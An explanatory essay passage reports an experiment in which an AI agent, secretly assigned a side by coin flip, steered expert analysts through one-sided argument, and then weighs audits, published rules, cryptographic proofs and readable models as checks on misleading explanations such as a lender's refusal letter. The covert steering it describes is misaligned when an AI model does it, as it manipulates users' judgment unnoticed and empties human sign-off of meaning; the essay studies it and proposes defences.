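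A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. A coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour in each of these decisions and in the final recommendation, and the participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, falsify nothing, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

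Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. An option was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent argued for it than when the agent argued against it. The 86% is a share of decisions, although some news reports gave it as a share of participants. Prior opinions offered limited protection, since participants who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases where the agent disagreed (Wright, 2026, *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*).

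The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the coin flips for the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdagdelen and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. If the result holds up, someone who steers the intermediate steps can largely determine the conclusion without arguing for it.

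Afterwards, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Wright adds that six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected the coin.

### Persuasion by one side of the case

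The agent gave true reasons that experts could evaluate, and it influenced them, in the paper's words, by "making the case for only one option". According to KIberblick, it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative, and in 39% of decisions the participants neither took a position nor asked about one.

The participants' behaviour can be read more charitably. Both options were sound, so an analyst lost little by accepting the agent's suggestion, and people who adopt a good argument do not usually say where they heard it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. In either case, most participants would probably have defended the opposite choices with equally respectable reasons if the coin tosses had gone the other way. Like an unfaithful AI explanation, their written justifications were plausible but left out what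 had decided their choices.

Expertise may protect people better against errors than against this kind of steering. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 professionals who took a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and checked the agent's work, even if they finished less. An expert can find an invalid step, but in the cooperative's data both options were right, so there was no error to find.

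The experiment used one task with invented data, and the agent was told to argue for a side. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and KIberblick reports that almost a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. People who know a subject well might resist more. But an agent can favor some options even without such instructions. KIberblick reports that when the researchers gave the agent no side to argue for, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten analysts who consult the same model may therefore agree, and a reader could mistake their agreement for ten independent judgments.

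Giving up the agent would be a poor solution. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 to 65 minutes with AI.

A signature is supposed to show that somebody exercised independent judgment. These analysts could have signed in good faith, and their signatures would have shown little more than the results of the coin flips. Blaming them would make little sense, because they had made no error and could not see the instructions. In a company, whoever wrote the agent's instructions should be the first to answer for the steering. Perhaps nobody chose a model's default preferences, but developers and deployers who have read these results can no longer treat the influence of those preferences as unforeseeable.

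KIberblick reports several of the researchers' suggestions. Agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own, and teams could decide which choices need independent judgment and set aside time for them. Before putting his name to an analysis, Turner wants to know how its conclusions might change under the alternatives. A company could also repeat the experiment on its own staff by randomly varying which of two acceptable options the agent favours. If staff nearly always follow the agent, the company should stop counting their approval as a check.

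### What each remedy can detect

An applicant cannot run such an experiment on her lender. Outside checks on explanations include audits, published rules for choosing reasons, cryptographic proofs and models simple enough to read. They catch different faults, as the refusal letter shows.

| Fault | Audit with access to the model | Published rule for choosing reasons | Cryptographic proof | Readable, published model |
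|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model penalises postcodes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Staff deleted the postcode from the letter | Yes | Only if someone can see the full scores | Yes | Yes |
| The lender chose a method that rarely names postcodes | Only with records of how it chose | Partly, since people can criticise the rule | No | Yes |
| Readers misunderstand an accurate letter | No | No | No | No |

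An auditor with access can submit the applicant's file twice, changing only the postcode, and see the score rise by 30 points. Bordt and colleagues object that such an auditor can find discrimination without the lender's explanations. She still has to read the letters to find misleading advice, however, and even then she cannot see which explanations the lender generated and threw away. An audit also describes the model on one day, and the lender may retrain it the next week. An auditor would need the agent's instructions and conversation records, as well as the model, to find steering like that in Anthropic's experiment.

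A published rule could require lenders to list an applicant's penalties, largest first, until they total at least the number of points the applicant was short. She was 27 points short and lost 30 for her postcode, so her letter would name only the postcode. Omitting it would then breach the rule rather than be a judgment call. But the rule alone wouldn't let her detect the breach, because she doesn't know how many points she lost for each factor. It could also leave her with one reason she can do little about and no advice. It is hard to write a rule this exact for a chatbot's prose. "Include the strongest reason against your recommendation" is a sensible requirement, but people will disagree about which reason is strongest.

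Cryptographic proof could help with the missing points. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The lender would first publish a commitment, a short code that ties it to one model without disclosing the model. With each letter, it would send a proof that the declared method, applied to that model and the applicant's file, produces exactly the stated reasons. If an employee later deleted the postcode from those reasons, the proof would fail. Lenders that use a method with a random element, such as LIME, would also have to take their random numbers from an outside source. Otherwise they could rerun the method until they liked the result.

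This answers the argument from trade secrecy, since applicants could check the letter without seeing the formula. But the proof verifies only the calculation, not whether the method is a good one. If the declared method lists only factors that applicants can change, the lender can prove that its misleading letter is genuine, and the certificate may make people trust the letter more. The proof also has to cover the decision itself, because otherwise the lender could commit to one model and use another. Producing such proofs takes much more computing than producing the explanation, and the amount grows with the size of the model. For a chatbot, a proof could show which model wrote a rationale and from which instructions, but not that the rationale describes how the model reached its answer.

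Rudin would avoid the problem by using readable models instead of opaque ones for decisions of this kind. An applicant who had the lender's scorecard could find the postcode penalty herself, whatever reasons the lender gave in its letter. She would then know what to contest, though publishing the scorecard would not make the penalty fair.

If the lender used a readable model and published it, competitors could see how it works, applicants could game it more easily, and on some data it would be less accurate. The lender could limit the first two problems by showing the model only to a regulator, but then applicants would again depend on someone else to check their letters. Readable models also can't replace chatbots, because nobody knows how to build one that can hold a conversation.

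None of these checks would reveal that readers misunderstand an accurate letter. A regulator could find out by showing the letter to a few hundred people and asking them why the applicant was refused the loan and what she should do next. If most of them said she should keep her job for longer, the letter would be misleading however the lender had produced it. Such a test is cheap, but a lender could also test several versions in private and use the one that misled the most people.
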